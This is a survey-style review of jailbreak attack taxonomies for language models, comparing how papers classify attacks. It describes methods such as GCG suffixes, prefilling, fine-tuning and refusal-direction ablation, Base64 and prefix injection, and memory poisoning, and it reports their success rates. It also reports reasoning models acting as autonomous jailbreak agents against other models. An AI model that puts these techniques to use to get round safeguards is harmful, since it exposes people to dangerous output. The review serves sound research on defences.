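A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it replies, so it can plan a conversation several messages ahead. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) tested whether such models could jailbreak other models without help beyond a system prompt. They used four attackers (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B), nine target models and 70 harmful requests. The system prompt gave the attacker its goal and advice on persuasion and handling refusals. The attacker then talked to the target for ten turns, and the target saw the whole conversation.

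Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. Hagendorff and colleagues scored 100 replies themselves, and their average scores were close to the judges'.

They report an overall success rate of 97.14%, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests received the top score at least once, from any of the 36 pairs of attacker and target, in any of the ten turns. Each request therefore had 360 chances to succeed. Top scores made up a much smaller share of all replies, from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for cybercrime. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later additions, repeats the 97.14% without this explanation, which makes the attack sound more reliable than it was.

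The results varied by both attacking model and target. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target for 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini for 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71% and Qwen3 235B for 13%. Of the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one such reply for 90% of the requests, GPT-4o for 61% and Claude 4 Sonnet for 3%, or two requests out of 70.

When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly, even the worst-performing target gave top-scoring replies to only about 4% of them, so the conversations made a large difference. They also tried DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on a subset of requests, and it got four top-scoring replies out of 900. This suggests that advanced reasoning is essential, as they conclude, but they tested only one non-reasoning attacker. Reasoning clearly isn't sufficient, since Qwen3 235B often revealed its tactics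 to the target or confused its role with the target's.

"Autonomous" also needs some qualification, because people supplied much of the method. The attackers mostly used strategies that the full system prompt suggested, and they didn't appear to succeed when the prompt contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The attack still counts as algorithmic because the model writes every message to the target after a neutral greeting.

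Hagendorff and colleagues regard these attackers as a distinct class, and the survey has a category for "autonomous agent-driven attacks". That category also includes investigator agents, models trained by reinforcement learning to find inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. In all of these cases, an AI system plans and conducts the attack.

This property doesn't determine how the attack works. The reasoning models used flattery or other ways of building rapport in about 85% of their messages, an educational or research framing in 69% and a hypothetical situation in 66%. These percentages miss any strategy that unfolds over several turns, because the model that labelled the messages was given each one separately. The attacks work by persuasion over several turns, and a person could have held the same conversations.

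A test of a defence suggests that gradual escalation matters too. Hagendorff and colleagues added an instruction to every message telling the target to refuse if any earlier message had asked for or escalated towards harm. With this instruction in place, DeepSeek-R1 got five top-scoring replies out of 900 on ten requests, and the average harm score was 0.86, compared with 1.84 in the main experiment. The instruction may also have made the targets more cautious in general, and the test didn't measure whether they remained helpful.

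The agent in *AutoRISE* can choose a cipher for one target and a many-shot prompt for another, so its attacks share neither a form nor a mechanism. It also revises its strategies using measured results, which makes it optimisation-based. "Agent-driven" is therefore more useful as an extra label for who runs the attack than as a separate category.

### Attacks that change the model or its reply

Some attacks can get an answer to a plain request, with no disguise or persuasion. Some of these change the decoding settings, while others alter the model's weights, its internal activity or the beginning of its reply.

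In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further on harmful examples. Yi and colleagues describe several studies in which the attack needed little training. In one, training on 100 harmful examples for less than an hour on one graphics processor made models much easier to jailbreak. In another, models trained on 340 examples produced harmful output 95% of the time. Even mostly harmless training data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Unlike a prompt, fine-tuning has a lasting effect, so the attacker doesn't have to overcome the same safeguards for each request.

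Another attack edits the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activations of open chat models by taking the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the part of the activations along this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added the direction. This attack requires access to the model's internals but no further training.

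In a prefilling attack, the attacker starts the model's reply with the kind of compliant opening, y_1 to y_M, that GCG tries to make more likely. The model then continues from

p(y_{M+1} | x, y_1, …, y_M)

The attacker writes the start of the model's reply, so they don't have to search for a prompt that makes the model likely to start that way. They need an interface that accepts a partly written reply, but don't need to see or change the weights.

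### Do these count as jailbreaks?

Yi and colleagues include fine-tuning because they sort attacks by how much of the target model the attacker can access. Their white-box class covers attacks that use gradients, attacks that use token probabilities, and fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues also list fine-tuning as a separate white-box category. Counting fine-tuning as a jailbreak makes sense if a jailbreak is anything that gets a safety-trained model to give forbidden answers. "White-box" is not quite accurate, though, because some providers will fine-tune a model for customers who never see its weights.

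Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning and prefilling because they want to evaluate failures that come from the model's own behaviour rather than from outside manipulation. They allow attackers to read a model's weights and compute gradients, so their limit applies only to what an attacker may alter.

That limit works well for fine-tuning, because the attacked model is no longer the one its developer trained. Prefilling is a harder case because it changes no weights, and the supplied opening is just more text for the model to read. Under this rule, a GCG suffix that leads the model to write a compliant opening counts as a jailbreak, but writing the same opening for the model does not. Prefilling is still worth reporting separately, because it tests whether a model can stop partway through a harmful answer, while GCG also tests whether the model will start one.

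MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, uses the narrowest definition of a jailbreak. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a prompt that a user writes to get round a deployed model's safety limits, which excludes fine-tuning and edits to activations. The paper argues that if a benchmark mixed these with prompts, no one could tell whether a failure came from the prompt or from the way the system was set up.

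They acknowledge that multi-turn attacks are an important threat, but exclude them because they say it is harder to label individual cases and run controlled tests when each message depends on the conversation so far. They also exclude "social-engineering-dominant" attacks, meaning those that deceive people, as in phishing. This exclusion doesn't cover prompts that persuade a model.

In the benchmark, Maple and colleagues say these limits apply to the current release, not the whole project. Because of these limits, a good score shows little about how well a model resists a persistent attacker. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026) makes this criticism of single-turn benchmarks in general, though Cisco sells AI security products and has an interest in the result.

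People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak partly because they have different purposes. A company that offers a model only through a chat window learns most from testing prompts and conversations. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights also has to consider fine-tuning and edits to activations, since anyone who downloads the model can try them. If a classification records whether each attack alters the prompt, the reply, the activations or the weights, both can use it without agreeing on a definition.

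### Images and audio

Researchers also disagree about attacks that use images or sound. According to Yi and colleagues, an earlier survey by Shayegani and colleagues makes attacks on models with several kinds of input a top-level class. MLCommons instead treats images as another medium. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, its jailbreak benchmark project covers text-only attacks and attacks that combine text with an image. The February 2026 methodology also applies its taxonomy of text attacks to models that read images. The current release leaves images out because they require different assumptions about access and different ways of evaluating replies. Those differences are reasons to test image attacks separately, but they don't imply a different mechanism.

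The second approach is more convincing for most attacks. Best-of-N works on text, images and speech by making random edits to each, and a picture of a written request is a kind of encoding. But the medium can change how an attacker searches. A pixel's brightness can vary almost continuously, so a gradient search on an image largely avoids the rounding problem that makes continuous relaxation difficult for text.

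## How do taxonomies based on access and construction divide attacks?

A survey of every kind of jailbreak needs more categories than optimisation, side-channel and distribution. Many surveys start by dividing attacks according to two properties, what the attacker can see of the target model and how the attacker makes the prompt. But few published schemes use only these two properties, and some use six or seven at the same level.

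### Sorting by access

Yi and colleagues first divide attacks by how transparent the target model is to the attacker, then divide each half into three types.

| Access | Type | What the attacker does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Gradient-based | Builds the prompt from the target's gradients | GCG, AutoDAN (Zhu and colleagues) |
| White-box | Logits-based | Uses or changes the scores that the model gives each possible next token | COLD, weak-to-strong jailbreaking |
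| White-box | Fine-tuning-based | Retrains the target on harmful examples | Training on 100 harmful examples |
| Black-box | Template completion | Puts the request into a prepared story, set of examples or piece of code | DeepInception, many-shot prompts |
| Black-box | Prompt rewriting | Rewrites the request in a cipher or rare language, or with a genetic algorithm | CipherChat, ArtPrompt, GPTFuzzer |
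| Black-box | Generation by a language model | Has an attacker model write or improve the prompt | PAIR, TAP |

The scheme comes from a survey by Yi and colleagues, who also classify defences by whether they work on the prompt or change the model. They chart which defences have worked against which attacks, so the attack types are meant to help a developer find a suitable defence.

The top division has a clear criterion, but the black-box types don't share one. Template completion describes the form of the finished prompt, and generation by a language model describes the tool that wrote it. Prompt rewriting covers both a form (ciphers and rare languages) and a search procedure (genetic algorithms). GPTFuzzer fits all three types because it starts from templates, searches by mutating them, and uses a language model to make the mutations.

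Yi and colleagues also put some attacks on the wrong side of the main division. They list Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN as black-box, although it needs the target's output probabilities. They classify an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, often called LAA, as gradient-based, although it uses no gradients. LAA changes a few random tokens in a suffix and keeps the change if it makes the first word of a compliant reply more likely.

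Sources disagree on LAA's access label. Yi and colleagues classify it as white-box, Park and colleagues as grey-box, and Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, as black-box. Grey-box fits best because LAA needs token probabilities but not weights. A scheme with only white-box and black-box categories has to classify it less accurately.

Papers also define "white-box" differently. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a white-box attacker can read the training data, change any parameter and fine-tune the model. Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning, so a defence tested against white-box attacks under their definition may not have been tested against fine-tuning attacks.

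A more recent paper, *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), also divides attacks by access first. It classifies 116 attacks, including attacks on AI agents, which can use tools and remember earlier tasks. It sorts white-box attacks by optimisation mechanism and black-box attacks by the part of the agent involved: the user's messages, planning and reasoning, tools, memory, or communication with other agents. In MINJA, a memory attack, the attacker gets an agent to store text that affects its behaviour when it retrieves the text later.

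That arrangement suits someone securing an agent, who needs to know which connections to guard. It is less useful for comparing ordinary jailbreaks, because PAIR, ArtPrompt and the attack-strategy system AutoDAN-Turbo all fall under user messages. The two halves also classify attacks by different properties, so if an attacker used gradients to write a text and then planted it in an agent's memory, the attack would need a label from each half. Mia and colleagues reduce this problem by recording the injection channel as a separate property.

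### Sorting by how the prompt was made

*EasyJailbreak* divides attacks into human design, long-tail encoding and prompt optimisation, the same three categories as *You Know What I'm Saying*. Human design includes DeepInception and prompts with harmful examples. Long-tail encoding includes CipherChat, translation into rare languages and CodeChameleon. Prompt optimisation includes GCG, PAIR and GPTFuzzer. *EasyJailbreak* groups its test results by these categories.

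The groups are named for who wrote the prompt, what kind of input safety training missed, or how a program searched. Long-tail encodings are usually human designs too, since a person chose the cipher. *EasyJailbreak* puts JailBroken, a collection of attacks, under human design, although its version of the collection includes Base64 and ROT13, a form of the Caesar cipher. It puts CipherChat, which also uses a Caesar cipher, under long-tail encoding.

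The components in the framework's software classify attacks better than its three groups do. The software builds each attack from up to four components. A mutator changes the prompt, a constraint discards versions that are likely to fail, a selector picks the most promising candidates, and an evaluator judges the reply. JailBroken, DeepInception, CipherChat and the translation attack have no selector or constraint and use the same kind of evaluator. They differ only in the mutator, so this classification doesn't separate human design from long-tail encoding. The components also show what attacks in different groups have in common. Both GPTFuzzer and the translation attack can translate a prompt, but GPTFuzzer does so as one step in a search.

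However, the components describe one implementation of an attack and may not match its original design. For example, *EasyJailbreak* lists no selector for AutoDAN, although AutoDAN's genetic search has to choose which prompts to keep. A missing component is therefore weak evidence that an attack lacks that step.

*JailbreakRadar* sorts attacks first by whether they change the forbidden request and then, if they do, by how the attacker produces the changed prompt. Chu and colleagues developed the scheme to compare attacks under the same test conditions, and they say that attacks could also be sorted by access.

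The taxonomy's attack types changed between versions. An early list on the project's web page, *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, has 14 attacks in four types. The 2024 version of the paper, *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, has 17 attacks in six types. The 2025 version keeps the six types but renames "parameter-based" to "generation-parameter-based".

| Attack | Type in the four-type version | Type in the six-type version | Starts from an existing jailbreak prompt? |
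|---|---|---|---|
| Three prompts from the internet | Human-based | Human-based | Not applicable |
| Base64, Zulu, a combined attack | Obfuscation-based | Obfuscation-based | Not applicable |
| DrAttack | Not included | Obfuscation-based | No |
| AutoDAN (Liu and colleagues), GPTFuzzer | Optimisation-based | Heuristic-based | Yes |
| LAA | Not included | Heuristic-based | Yes |
| GCG, COLD, PAIR, TAP | Optimisation-based | Feedback-based | No |
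| MasterKey | Optimisation-based | Fine-tuning-based | Yes |
| AdvPrompter | Not included | Fine-tuning-based | No |
| Generation exploitation | Parameter-based | Generation-parameter-based | Not applicable |

All seven attacks in the old optimisation-based type moved, and every other attack stayed where it was. The new definitions explain the split by how much each method depends on an existing jailbreak prompt, called a seed. A seed reduces how many possibilities a heuristic method has to try, while feedback-based methods need less searching and can start without one. The 2024 version attributed the need for seeds to the greater complexity of heuristic algorithms, which is less convincing because a random search can be very simple.

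AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and LAA start from a seed, unlike GCG, COLD, PAIR and TAP, so "seeded" and "unseeded" would be clearer names for the two types. Chu and colleagues define feedback broadly enough that it would cover both, since they include any method that improves prompts using a jailbreak score and an objective. The distinction between seeded and unseeded attacks is useful in practice because seeded attacks were much easier to block in the same paper's tests of defences.

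Chu and colleagues moved MasterKey for a different reason: its designers had fine-tuned a language model to write jailbreak prompts. They placed it with AdvPrompter in a new fine-tuning-based type. But MasterKey's code was unavailable, so they tested a substitute without the fine-tuning that defines this type, in which GPT-4 rewrote an existing jailbreak using instructions from the MasterKey paper.

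The label "fine-tuning-based" also means different things in different papers. In *JailbreakRadar*, the attacker fine-tunes a separate model to write prompts and leaves the target unchanged, whereas in Yi and colleagues' scheme, the attacker fine-tunes the target.

The first question, whether the attack changes the request, has a clear yes-or-no answer. But *JailbreakRadar* has only one type for attacks that leave the request unchanged, and it covers only those that alter the decoding settings. Fine-tuning the target and editing its activations also leave the request unchanged, so they would need new types. Chu and colleagues gave attacks on decoding settings their own type because they work so differently from the rest, and the same argument would apply to fine-tuning and activation editing.

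### Sorting by mechanism

Xu and colleagues sort 34 attacks into seven types by "underlying mechanism". If an attack uses several mechanisms, they classify it by the dominant one. Each type's name refers to a different property.

| Type | Property behind the name | Number of attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprobe-based | Signal that guides the attack | 9 | GCG |
| Strategy-based | Persuasion, framing or other tactic in the prompt | 8 | DAN |
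| LLM-based | Tool that writes the prompt | 6 | PAIR |
| Multi-round | Number of turns | 5 | Crescendo |
| Flaw-based | Weakness in the target | 3 | CipherChat |
| Shuffle-based | Small edits to the text | 2 | Best-of-N |
| Template-based | Material the attack starts from | 1 | GPTFuzzer |

"Mechanism" is broad enough to cover all seven properties, so the types can overlap. If a language model wrote a persuasive conversation in Zulu, the attack would be LLM-based, strategy-based, multi-round and flaw-based. To classify it, Xu and colleagues would have to decide which of these properties mattered most.

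They also record several properties in separate columns, including granularity (whether the attack works on tokens or whole prompts), access, and whether the attack needs repeated feedback from the target. These columns are more consistent than the types because each covers only one property.

Some columns mostly repeat the types. Only the logprobe-based and shuffle-based attacks work on tokens. Six of the nine logprobe-based attacks have full white-box access. The other three have black-box access to the target and use a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the target during the search. All attacks of the other types are black-box.

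Four of the eight strategy-based attacks use repeated feedback, as do four of the six LLM-based attacks and one of the two shuffle-based attacks. Someone deciding whether to limit repeated queries would therefore learn more from the feedback column than from the name of the type. Xu and colleagues use the scheme to compare attacks and to choose 13 of them for a benchmark.

*Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* divides attacks into six families in its current version:

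- **Human-crafted semantic attacks** include role-play, Crescendo, word-substitution ciphers and ArtPrompt.
- **Optimisation-based attacks** include GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and GPTFuzzer.
- **Model-exploiting attacks** include planting a hidden trigger in training data and changing the model's activations.
- **Cross-modal and cross-lingual attacks** use images or languages that safety training covered poorly.
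- **Autonomous agent-driven attacks** include the reasoning models that Hagendorff and colleagues tested.
- **Reasoning-exploiting attacks** interfere with the target's step-by-step reasoning. In one of them, H-CoT, the attacker edits reasoning text that the model produced and inserts it into the original request.

The survey says it follows *JailbreakRadar* in sorting attacks by how they are generated "rather than surface-level modalities", but it defines one of its own families by modality and language. It defines the others by who designed the prompt, how a program searched, what the attacker altered, who ran the attack and which part of the target's processing was vulnerable.

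Taxonomies based on access and construction can put closely related attacks in different categories. A request in a word-substitution cipher is classed as a human-crafted attack, while the same request in Zulu is grouped with adversarial images. An attack by Sabbaghi and colleagues is classed as agent-driven, although a loss guides its reasoning, which would make it optimisation-based as well. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking is grouped with attacks that plant hidden triggers, but it only changes the probabilities during decoding.

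The survey also says that optimisation-based attacks need white-box or grey-box access, but it includes PAIR in that family and describes PAIR as black-box. The requirement applies to GCG and AutoDAN, but not to the whole family.

Attacks increasingly combine categories, according to the survey, which cites investigator agents as an example. These agents use reinforcement learning to find readable strategies like those a person might devise. The six families are more useful as a guide to recent developments than as a way to sort attacks. The last two cover what was new in 2025 and 2026.

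### When a prompt works on another model

Access-based schemes assume the attacker searches on the same model they attack. GCG suffixes found on open models and then used against closed ones violate that assumption.

Chu and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by creating prompts on the open model Vicuna and sending them to eight other models. AutoDAN's prompts succeeded for 82% of requests to PaLM 2, a closed Google model, compared with 47% for the plain requests. On GPT-3.5, the rates were 58% and 44%. On GPT-4, AutoDAN's prompts did slightly worse than the plain requests, at 34% compared with 38%.

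GCG transferred poorly in this test, averaging 35% across the eight models, compared with 40% for plain requests. Zou and colleagues had much better results on GPT-3.5, but they searched on several open models at once and counted a success if any of several suffixes worked. Whether a white-box attack threatens a closed model therefore depends on the attack, the models and the number of prompts the attacker tries.

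The averages also understate the effect for some requests, because the test included others that models often answer without an attack, such as requests for help with political campaigning. Transferred prompts made little difference to success on these, or even reduced it. For requests about illegal activities, plain prompts succeeded 3% of the time and transferred prompts 26%.

LAA and AutoDAN had the highest average success rates after transfer, at 63% and 55%. Both start from human-written jailbreak templates, and Chu and colleagues suggest that LAA transferred well because its templates suit many models. If so, much of LAA's success on a new model comes from text that required no access to any model's internals, and the white-box or grey-box label describes a less important part of the attack.

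Researchers classify transfer attacks in different ways. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) studies attackers with only black-box access, but it includes a category of "white-box transferable" attacks for prompts made with another model's gradients. *One Leak Away* (2025) adds a "no-box" level for attackers who build a prompt without being able to query the target. It lists GCG as white-box and the version of GCG that searches on several models as no-box. It also considers attackers who can't see a company's fine-tuned model but can search on the public model it was fine-tuned from.

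These additions all address the same omission, that an attacker may have different access to the model used in the search and to the target model. Giving each attack a separate access value for each model would be clearer.

| Attack | Access to another model during the search | Access to the target during the search |
|---|---|---|
| GCG on an open target | None needed | White-box |
| GCG with transfer | White-box | None |
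| PAL | White-box | Grey-box |
| PAIR | Ability to run an attacker model | Black-box |

PAL, by Sitawarin and colleagues, shows why a single label isn't enough. It uses the gradients of an open model to shortlist suffixes, then queries the target and uses its replies and loss to choose among them. Yi and colleagues describe it under white-box gradient attacks, while Xu and colleagues call it black-box with a surrogate. Each label is partly right but leaves out something a defender would want to know. For instance, if the target's provider stopped returning token probabilities, PAL would lose one of its signals, while transferred GCG suffixes would work as before.

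### What access tells a defender

Access is still a good guide to who can mount an attack. Pan and colleagues argue that black-box attacks are the more realistic threat to proprietary models because users can't reach the weights or the training system. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* likewise associates black-box attacks with commercial services and white-box attacks with models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its weights private can reasonably set aside attacks that edit them, since no transferred prompt can do the same thing. It can't set aside GCG as easily, because GCG prompts optimized on other models can transfer to its own.

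The level of access an attack requires also roughly indicates the equipment an attacker needs. Chu and colleagues note that GCG should run on at least one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, while some black-box attacks need no graphics processor at all. Xu and colleagues add that attacks on whole prompts tend to need fewer queries and less computation per candidate than attacks on tokens.

The access an attack needs doesn't reliably predict how long it takes to run. When Chu and colleagues ran attacks on Vicuna for all 160 of their test requests, the white-box attacks GCG and AutoDAN took 1,520 and 467 minutes, while the black-box attacks PAIR and TAP took 619 and 728. These times are approximate because several attacks had to wait for replies from commercial models.

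Black-box attacks also differ in the resources they use. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that CipherChat applies a fixed transformation, Best-of-N depends on repeated calls to the target, and PAIR and TAP need calls to an attacker model as well. A limit on queries would hamper Best-of-N much more than CipherChat, even though a scheme based on access puts them in the same group.

The resources an attack uses per request can depend on how many requests the attacker has. On Vicuna, AdvPrompter took 1,245 minutes, including the time to train its generator, but a trained generator could write prompts for all 160 requests in about 40 minutes. A defender estimating the resources an attack needs should therefore know the set-up time, the computation per request, the number of calls to each model and the access required.

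## How do taxonomies based on the exploited weakness divide attacks?

Some taxonomies sort attacks by the weakness they exploit, because classifying them by access and construction shows who could carry them out but not why they work on a safety-trained model. Ideally, a developer who fixes a weakness will stop every attack that depends on it.

### Two ways that safety training fails

Most of these taxonomies build on *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The second, mismatched generalisation, means that safety training covers a narrower range of abilities than the model gains in pre-training.

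Prefix injection is an example of competing objectives. The prompt tells the model to begin its reply by agreeing. This instruction looks harmless, and training penalises models for refusing harmless instructions, so the model follows it. After that opening, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of the text, so the model's pre-training favours an answer.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. Prefix injection worked on GPT-4 for 22% of them. When the required opening was only a greeting, the rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% for plain requests. Refusal suppression, which forbids the usual wording of a refusal, worked for 25% of requests, and for none when they reversed the rules. The content of the instructions seems to matter, although 22% of 32 requests is only seven successes.

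Their example of mismatched generalisation is Base64. Requests encoded this way succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. The rate was only 3% on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the theory predicts. That model mostly couldn't follow the encoded text, and 91% of its outcomes were unclear.

The Base64 attack also asked for an encoded reply. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4's rate fell to 9%. Wei and colleagues infer that the first words of a reply help the model decide whether to refuse, which prefix injection also exploits. Their two examples may therefore work in partly the same way.

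Attacks that exploited both weaknesses worked better than attacks that exploited only one. An attack that combined prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64 succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4 and 66% of requests to Claude v1.3.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) also combines attacks, to test whether those a model resists individually can succeed together. It treats this as a test of mismatched generalisation, which it defines loosely as a failure against unknown attack patterns. Almost any successful new attack would meet that definition, including one that set helpfulness against safety.

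### Weaknesses defined by training data

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, keep both causes and add a third, lack of robustness. They define all three by the text used in training. Let S be all the text used in pre-training. Developers then train the model on a much smaller set of responses that people have rated. Let H be the responses rated helpful and D those rated harmful. A response can belong to both, as accurate instructions for making a weapon might. The taxonomy has four categories:

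- **Competing objectives** covers the overlap between H and D, where the model may put helpfulness first.
- **Mismatched generalisation** covers the parts of S that the rated responses don't reach.
- **Lack of robustness** covers the parts of D with too few examples for the model to learn a reliable refusal.
- **Mixed attacks** exploit at least two of these weaknesses.

A role-play prompt belongs under competing objectives because it gives the model a second goal, staying in character, that conflicts with refusing. A cipher belongs under mismatched generalisation. A GCG suffix belongs under lack of robustness, which Peláez-González and colleagues also describe as sensitivity to small changes that wouldn't affect a person. LAA, which adds a suffix found by random search to a hand-written template, has all three labels because the suffix exploits a lack of robustness and the template exploits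 the other two weaknesses.

Mismatched generalisation means that the rated data has no relevant examples, and lack of robustness means that it has too few. These definitions are clear but hard to apply, because the data is usually private and only the developer can check which is true.

Some placements also seem to depend on how the attack was built. The taxonomy puts PAIR under competing objectives and TAP under lack of robustness, although TAP is essentially PAIR with branching and pruning. Those additions change how the attacker searches, but they don't seem to change which weakness the attack exploits.

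### Seven families and a red-teaming challenge

*Guarding the Guardrails* sorts attacks by what the prompt does to get past the model's safeguards. Its seven families come mainly from earlier taxonomies, which the researchers merged and refined using attacks from a red-teaming challenge. In the challenge, 48 master's students each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand, and 185 of the attacks succeeded.

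| Family | What the prompt does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Plants false facts, harmful examples or gradual escalation in the conversation | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Gives the model a role or sets the request in a story | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Appeals to evidence, authority, emotion or urgency | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model or splits the task into pieces | 13.1% |
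| Goal conflict | Adds an instruction that conflicts with refusing | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Pretends that the user or model has special permissions | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text of the request | 9.4% |

"Data poisoning" is a confusing name here because it usually means tampering with training data. Two of the other families match the causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. Goal conflict corresponds to competing objectives, and encoding corresponds to mismatched generalisation. The remaining families describe tactics, which can be clear from the prompt even when the weakness they exploit is unknown.

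The success rates don't reliably show which family is strongest. Most conversations combined several techniques, so one success could count towards several families. The students' tasks also ranged from obtaining harmful instructions to getting the model to reveal a hidden word, and one task had a success rate of 48%. The low rate for encoding may be partly due to a 7-billion-parameter model's limited ability to read codes.

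Automated search appears only in an appendix because the students had too little time to run it and because the researchers consider it a separate dimension, since it describes how an attacker finds a prompt.

GCG doesn't fit this arrangement well, because a gibberish suffix has no obvious tactic. The taxonomy lists automatically discovered trigger phrases under encoding and obfuscation. But when students pasted in ready-made suffixes, the researchers labelled those conversations "Automatic Attacks" and left them out of the seven families. These conversations had the highest success rate of all, with 12 of 51 succeeding.

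The researchers also tested whether the taxonomy helps a model detect attacks. They gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful jailbreak conversations. It recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. None of the conversations was harmless, so the taxonomy may simply have made GPT-5 more likely to flag any conversation. When GPT-5 had to name the techniques, it found 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and still only 26% with it.

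### Separating the weakness from the operation

Zhou and colleagues use two taxonomies side by side. The operational one classifies attacks by how they interact with the target, whether their prompts read naturally, which models they need access to and what any attacker model does. The technical one classifies them by the weakness they exploit. Two of its four weaknesses, rare kinds of input and patterns of human behaviour that the model has learned to follow, come from training. The other two, limited attention and dependence on the words the model has already written, arise while the model runs.

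Attention is the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when computing what comes next. Zhou and colleagues define how far a rewritten prompt T(x) draws attention away from a harmful request x as

D(T(x)) = (|T(x)| / |x|) × (attention on distracting tokens / attention on harmful tokens)

The first ratio compares the lengths of the two texts. If an attacker puts a 20-token request in a 2,000-token prompt, the first ratio is 100. If the distracting tokens get 90% of the attention and the harmful tokens get 10%, the second ratio is 9 and D is 900. Many-shot prompts mainly raise the first ratio, and a distracting task such as decoding a message can raise the second.

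The formula makes the idea precise, but the labels aren't based on measured values of D. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some quantities in their formulas can't yet be measured, and that no one has a principled way to determine how much each weakness contributes to an attack's success.

Allowing several labels means an attack need not be forced into one category, but some of the labels are surprising. GCG is labelled as exploiting both dependence on earlier words and learned human behaviour. The first label fits because GCG searches for a string that makes the model begin its reply by complying. The second is odd because that string is gibberish. GCG may have received this label because it uses search, and "search-based" is a subtype of the human-behaviour category.

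| Taxonomy | GCG suffix | Cipher | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Not classified | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives |
| Peláez-González and colleagues | Lack of robustness | Mismatched generalisation | Competing objectives |
| *Guarding the Guardrails* | Encoding and obfuscation by definition, "Automatic Attacks" in the data | Encoding and obfuscation | Impersonation and fiction |
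| Zhou and colleagues | Dependence on earlier words, learned behaviour | Rare input, limited attention | Learned behaviour, limited attention |

The taxonomies largely agree about ciphers. They disagree most about optimised suffixes, whose text gives the fewest clues to why they work.

### Do attacks with the same cause share a remedy?

If a taxonomy is right about why attacks work, it should help developers choose defences. Zhou and colleagues suggest some for each weakness but don't test them. Safety training in more languages and domains should help against rare inputs, and training on role-play and appeals to authority should help against learned behaviour. A system could split long prompts into segments to counter distraction, or check a reply while the model is writing it to counter dependence on earlier words.

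The best evidence for a shared remedy comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which argues that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. People who write training examples rarely begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal gets little training in recovering from a harmful opening.

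Qi and colleagues compared how safety-trained models and the base models they came from predict the text of harmful answers. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers made the base models start their replies with a refusal, the share of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B's base model fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the refusal's wording. A model can therefore seem safe mainly because it has learned how to start a refusal.

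This could explain four kinds of attack that other taxonomies classify separately. A GCG suffix makes a compliant opening more likely, prefilling supplies one, and altered decoding settings can produce one by chance. Fine-tuning has its largest effect on the first tokens of the response. Six training steps on harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Qi and colleagues then trained a model on replies that start harmfully and turn into refusals. Because the four attacks share a cause, this training made the model more resistant to three of them (suffixes, prefilling and altered decoding). Fine-tuning attacks needed a different remedy, a training objective that limits how much the first tokens of a reply can change. This objective only helps if the developer controls the fine-tuning, because someone who has downloaded the weights can use any objective.

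*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) goes further, saying that nearly all recent jailbreaks exploit this weakness. If so, the weakness is very important for defence but of little use for classification, because nearly all attacks would fall into the same family. Qi and colleagues discuss four attacks, none of which is a cipher or persuasion attack.

Results from Wei and colleagues count against the idea that attacks exploiting the same weakness share a remedy. They attribute three attacks to competing objectives: a role-play prompt called AIM, refusal suppression, and a demand for short words, which makes the usual formal refusal less likely. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. That training apparently stopped AIM, which worked for 75% of requests on GPT-4 and for none on Claude v1.3. But refusal suppression still worked on Claude v1.3 for 16%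 of requests, and the demand for short words worked for 25%.

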